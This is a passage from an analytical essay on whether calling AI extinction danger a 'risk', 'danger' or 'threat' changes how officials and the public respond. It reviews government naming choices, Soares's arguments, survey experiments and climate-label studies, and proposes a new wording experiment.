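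A prohibition also needs a definition that a court can apply. The American laws use the number of calculations and revenue because both are easy to check, but neither shows whether a model surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. Legislators would forbid useful systems if they set the limit too low, and somebody might build a superintelligence just below it if they set it too high.

### What governments call their institutes and talks

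In the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (September 2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that countries compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. On this account, Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes American companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthiness, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which implies that no small group of countries should control it.

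Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with excessive regulation.

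Both governments kept using the word "risk". In its announcement, the American government promised to study "demonstrable risks", again giving cyberattacks and weapons as examples. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that people can already test for, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than MIRI's. The British institute still studies how people might lose control of AI, despite its new name. But the British government removed bias from the institute's remit while talking about security, not extinction.

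In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments used different names for the same talks. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but China also said it valued the American use of the other term. The governments expect to meet again by November.

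Neither name contains "risk" or "safety". The Chinese one would suit talks about almost any use of AI, from weapons to trade. The American one refers to a kind of machine but leaves open whether the government fears it or hopes to build it first. Trump has kept using the term. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls and outside auditors, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

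## Whether the choice of words changes what people think

Governments and campaigners choose names partly for the effect they hope the names will have. People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether talking plainly about extinction wins listeners over or puts them off, and both sides argue mostly from experience. Researchers have run a few experiments on how people react to language about AI, and many more on the names for climate change.

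### Whether to speak bluntly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners notice how a speaker feels about what he is saying. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if he seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if he presents it as a sensible concern. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark from any of them was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

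Soares is talking about what people say, not how forcefully they say it. He is happy for someone to tell a senator politely that the senator need not agree. He objects when people who fear superintelligence talk only about terrorists because that seems a safer subject.

Soares gives four reasons for this in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky. People can tell when a speaker's arguments are not his real reasons. Officials respond better to the real subject. Rules against deepfakes would do almost nothing to stop superintelligence. And there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

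Critics think that speakers who sound nearly certain lose credibility. Buck warned that when someone treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may feel insulted and may take the speaker for an ideologue. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept. For example, he thinks "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that an AI might want to take people's possessions. He admitted that he had once given a talk in which he seemed to treat strange beliefs as obvious, and that a blogger had criticized him for it.

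Other readers suggested that people can speak confidently about the danger without being nearly certain of extinction. One of them did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, but thought people could say just as confidently that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another noticed that Soares's examples of brave statements were all about the speaker's own views, as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it." In his examples of cowardly statements, speakers told listeners what "we can all agree" on. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% can present that as their own view and leave the listener free to disagree. If these readers are right, speakers may lose credibility by presuming agreement rather than by giving a high number.

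### One bill and a list of endorsements

Soares knew some of the people who drafted SB 1047, a California bill, and had advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to give the law real force. By his account, the first drafts had very little force, the legislature removed most of it, and the governor vetoed the bill after it passed. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law.

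Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would leave America behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares thought these comments showed that politicians did not realize the bill was about extinction. He partly blamed the bill's mildness, because people who believed everyone might die would probably ask for more than an annual report.

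A fact supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. The failure of SB 1047 fits both views, because the friend would expect a bill with too much alarm in it to fail, and Soares would expect the same of a bill with too little. Soares concedes that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

Newsom later signed SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety plans. The friend could cite this law as support, but Soares could reply that it does not stop anyone from building superintelligence. The two disagree about both what would count as success and how to achieve it.

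The evidence from endorsements is about as hard to interpret. Before the book came out, Soares and Yudkowsky asked many well-known people to praise it. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI did not want to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not do so in public. National security professionals were more receptive. Of the seven whom Soares remembered approaching, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

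Seven people is a very small sample. Even if only half of all such professionals would praise the book strongly, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that at least five of a random seven would. A larger problem is that nobody sent a milder book to seven similar people, so nobody knows how many would have endorsed it. The readers may also have liked the book for its arguments or style rather than its bluntness.

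The endorsements do show that a blunt book need not repel every sceptic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The endorsers also kept the word "risk". Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president on national security, called superhuman AI almost certain to annihilate humanity, and in the next sentence urged governments to "recognize the risks". Readers could hardly take "risks" there to mean a small chance.

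The endorsements led Soares's friend to slightly revise their view of what people in Washington would accept. But the friend pointed out that an approach that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023, when work on the bill was under way.

### Separating a word from an argument

Psychologists call it a framing effect when people judge the same facts differently because of how they are described. To measure one, researchers have to assign people at random to versions that differ only in the description. Suppose one campaign hands out a dry leaflet headed "AI risk", and another hands out a moving story headed "AI threat". If the second campaign recruits more volunteers, its organizers cannot tell whether the heading or the story made the difference.

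*Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, a study of the Taiwanese public, also distinguishes "labelling effects" from "framing effects". Labelling effects come from changing only the term, such as from "climate change" to "global warming". Framing effects come from tailoring information to a purpose, for example by presenting climate change as a matter of public health. The asteroid argument is about a label, while Soares's advice is mostly about content.

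Researchers also have to decide what to measure. A word could make people more worried without making them support a law, and people may support a law in a survey but never write to their representative about it.

The 56-year gap between AI researchers' forecasts for "tasks" and for "occupations" shows that wording can affect even experts. But these two words prompt people to think about different things, so the gap does not show that "risk" and "danger" would produce different answers about the same possible outcome.

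### Describing AI as if it could think

The closest thing to a test of how wording affects views of AI is a study of language that makes machines sound human. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 people.

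Most participants read neutral explanations of either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Each explanation came in two versions. Where one version of the chatbot text said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's views changed on thirteen measures, covering responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

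The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Bayes factors can therefore distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would equal human teachers.

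"Stochastic Parrots" warned that talk of "digital minds" would lead people to blame machines instead of their builders. Participants who read that chatbots "think" did not become noticeably more likely to hold the AI responsible, which counts against that concern. But they read the text only once, in a neutral article. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of such language might have an effect that a single reading does not, and that even a small effect could matter if it reached millions of people.

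A further 97 people did change their views after reading extracts from three articles about catastrophic dangers. They saw AI's effect on society as less positive (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The researchers did not compare this group with a control group. They also asked about testing with different questions before and after the reading, which may account for part of the drop in confidence.

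The results were inconclusive on whether the frightening articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI. The articles did not change whether people blamed users or developers for harm. So a text about catastrophe can make readers gloomier about AI in general without persuading them of the danger Soares wants them to understand.

At least one of the extracts warned of "looming risks," using the word he finds too weak, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. The reading as a whole evidently still alarmed people, though nobody knows whether "threats" would have alarmed them more.

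### An hour of argument at Harvard

When Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026, the audience estimated the danger before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who attended. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

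The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. The median of 89 answers is the 45th from the lowest. If that person's estimate moves from 59% to 61%, it falls in the 60–80% range instead of 40–60%, and the median jumps by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the people chose the same range both times.

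The people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | None | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | None | 20% | −4 points |

None of the experts raised their estimates, and two (20%) lowered them. This is only weak evidence that near-certainty reduces credibility, because two people is a small number and they may have been persuaded by Kestin's objections, such as his suggestion that chatbots could be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

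The audience had chosen to attend, about half of them did not complete both surveys, and there was no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker expected it, although the survey was anonymous. Soares and Kestin wrote the report on the survey themselves. A future organizer could create a control group by giving out tickets by lottery and also surveying the people who missed out.

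The event tested an argument and a speaker, so we cannot use it to measure the effect of any single word. But we can compare its audience with others, because one question repeated the 2023 statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording was identical each time, so the differences must come from who answered, when, and in what setting.

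The answers also show why researchers should distinguish how likely people think a catastrophe is from whether they support action to prevent it. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the chance of catastrophe below 40%. Since 93% wanted the danger to be a global priority, at least 36% must have held both views. However, agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, and the survey had no question about whether people would accept higher taxes or slower medical research for the sake of safety.

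### Headlines about extinction

Critics focused on AI's present harms fear that stories about extinction will distract the public from them. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about extinction, about present harms or about benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

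The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on people's ratings, in points on the scale shown.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| How likely present harms are (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious present harms would be (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

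The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of the figures in the other three rows are also rises, whereas they should be falls if readers had a limited amount of concern to divide. The only fall, of 0.42 points in May, did not recur in the larger June experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. That many tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would on average produce three or four false alarms by luck alone, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, the fall in May narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence. The only clear results in the table are the two in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in February, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause.

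In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

Someone who worries about distraction can still object to the method. Participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister dividing a budget has to spend less on one danger to spend more on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects what institutions fund and regulate.

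The experiments also varied the topic people read about rather than the name for it. Some people read about extinction and others about biased software, so the results cannot show whether either group would have reacted differently to the word "danger".

### Which messages people prefer

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue against Soares's approach as a way to win over the public. They want strong rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, but think campaigners should talk about jobs and children. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages and asked people which was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. Participants typically answered 15 of these questions and saw each message about three times.

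Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups. The theme of a message mattered more than its technique, but for jobs and children, messages that emphasized a risk did better than those that appealed to expert agreement or told a story. So presenting something as a risk can help when the harm is easy to picture, although this again does not isolate the effect of the word "risk".

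The method ranks the messages but cannot show how much any of them moved people. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, had made people eager to act. People may also be wrong about what would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues found in discussion groups that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the vote may therefore lead few people to write to Congress.

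Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons for the poor result, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested these directly for AI. People tend to defend themselves against reminders of death, so a title like the one on Soares's book may catch their attention and then make them dismiss the message. People also underestimate how fast things grow when they keep doubling, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives.

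Neither the newcomers at Harvard nor Hou's readers dismissed the message. But the newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and Hou and colleagues paid their readers $16.50 each and checked that they had done the reading. Somebody looking through the news on a phone can stop at the headline, so an argument that persuades people who hear all of it may still be a poor way to get people's attention.

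Surveys show a similar gap between concern and priority. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a 2025 five-country survey about important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many people worry about AI when asked about it but seldom think of it otherwise.

Both sides could be right about their own audiences, because Soares was mainly describing officials and national security experts, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested the general public. Their deeper disagreement is about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to how concerns about air quality and wildlife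 came together as "the environment". They admit the result might be only age limits for chatbots. Soares thinks the world is very unlikely to stop superintelligence by accident while trying to solve something else. Experiments on messages can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the laws would do after they passed.

### "Climate change" and "climate crisis"

People who find "climate change" too mild have switched to stronger terms, as critics of "AI risk" propose to do. In 2019 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, began to prefer "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" to convey urgency. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) tested whether such terms work by randomly assigning 5,137 Americans to questions that used "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate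 justice".

The stronger terms did not make the problem seem more urgent. People found "climate change" and "global warming" the most familiar and the most concerning, and "climate justice" the least. The choice of term had less effect on whether people would support climate policies or eat less red meat, though "climate justice" again did worst. Participants were generally less concerned, and less willing to act, when they did not know the term. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), advises people to avoid "overheated language" and keep to the familiar names.

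Political party made a large difference even when the wording was the same. Among people asked about "global warming", 96% of Democrats were willing to support climate policies, compared with 61% of Republicans, according to the USC Price School.

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) covered more of the world, with two experiments on 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. It found that no term made people more willing to act. According to The Psychologist, the terms also had no effect on concern about the climate or on support for policies such as carbon taxes. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues had slightly different findings on concern, but neither team found that a stronger name increased support for policy.

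In 2011 Schuldt and colleagues reported that Americans were 6.3 percentage points more likely to believe in "climate change" than in "global warming". The difference came from Republicans, among whom it was 16.2 points. In 2020 *The Psychologist* reported that word choice no longer seemed to matter. A label can affect one group for a time and then lose its influence, perhaps because people have made up their minds about the issue. If opinions about AI are less settled than opinions about the climate, a label could matter more for AI now than "climate crisis" did in 2024.

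The parallel is also imperfect because "climate emergency" may have done badly for being less familiar, whereas everybody knows the words "risk", "danger" and "threat". The climate experiments are a reason to be wary of inventing a new term for the danger from AI, or of using a specialist one such as "misalignment" with the public, but they are weaker evidence about which of three common words to choose.

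Danielle Goldwert, who worked on the international study, told Grist that "compelling narratives" and concrete information might do more than particular terms. Hou and colleagues found something similar for AI, with frightening articles changing some opinions and humanlike wording changing hardly any. But people can also care about a name for reasons other than persuasion. In Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), a writer who knew of both climate studies argued during the Los Angeles fires that words matter even if they do not inspire anyone to act.

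### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes "AI risk" to "AI danger" or "AI threat" and keeps everything else the same. It would be fairly easy to run. Participants could read a short statement, attributed to a scientist, containing the sentence "Advanced AI poses a serious risk to humanity." A third of them would see that wording, and the others would see "danger" or "threat" instead of "risk."

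Half of each group should also read that the scientist puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. This would test why "risk" can sound small. If listeners assume that a speaker would mention a high probability, people who read "risk" without a number should guess that the scientist has a low one in mind. The choice of word should then make little difference once they see the 60%. If the word itself makes a danger feel minor, people who read "risk" should remain less worried even when they know the number. Speakers could solve the problem in the first case by stating their estimate, but in the second they would need another word.

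Another group should read a full page of argument, so that researchers could compare the effect of changing a word with the effect of giving reasons. To test whether near-certainty reduces credibility, they could give some participants a figure of 95% instead of 60% and ask everyone how much they trust the scientist.

The researchers should also ask what kind of event people imagine. "Threat" might make them think of an enemy, and "risk" of an accident. Two equally worried readers could then want different laws, since one might want to build defences and the other to inspect laboratories. So the survey should ask separately how worried people are, whether they support a duty to publish safety plans, and whether they support a ban on superintelligence. It should end by offering people a real petition to sign, and the researchers should ask the main questions again a month later.

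The experiment would need many participants, because the effect of one word is probably small. Suppose 50% of people who read "risk" support a ban, and 53% of those who read "threat" do. To have a four in five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,350 people for each word, or roughly 13,000 for all three. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 4,700 people in all. A small experiment could easily miss a three-point difference, even though three points would be enough to decide a close referendum.

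None of this would settle Soares's dispute with his friend, which is about how politicians react. Campaigners could study that directly, since they already write to American state legislators, of whom there are several thousand. They could write plainly of extinction to a randomly chosen half and send the other half a milder letter, then count how many in each half agree to a meeting.
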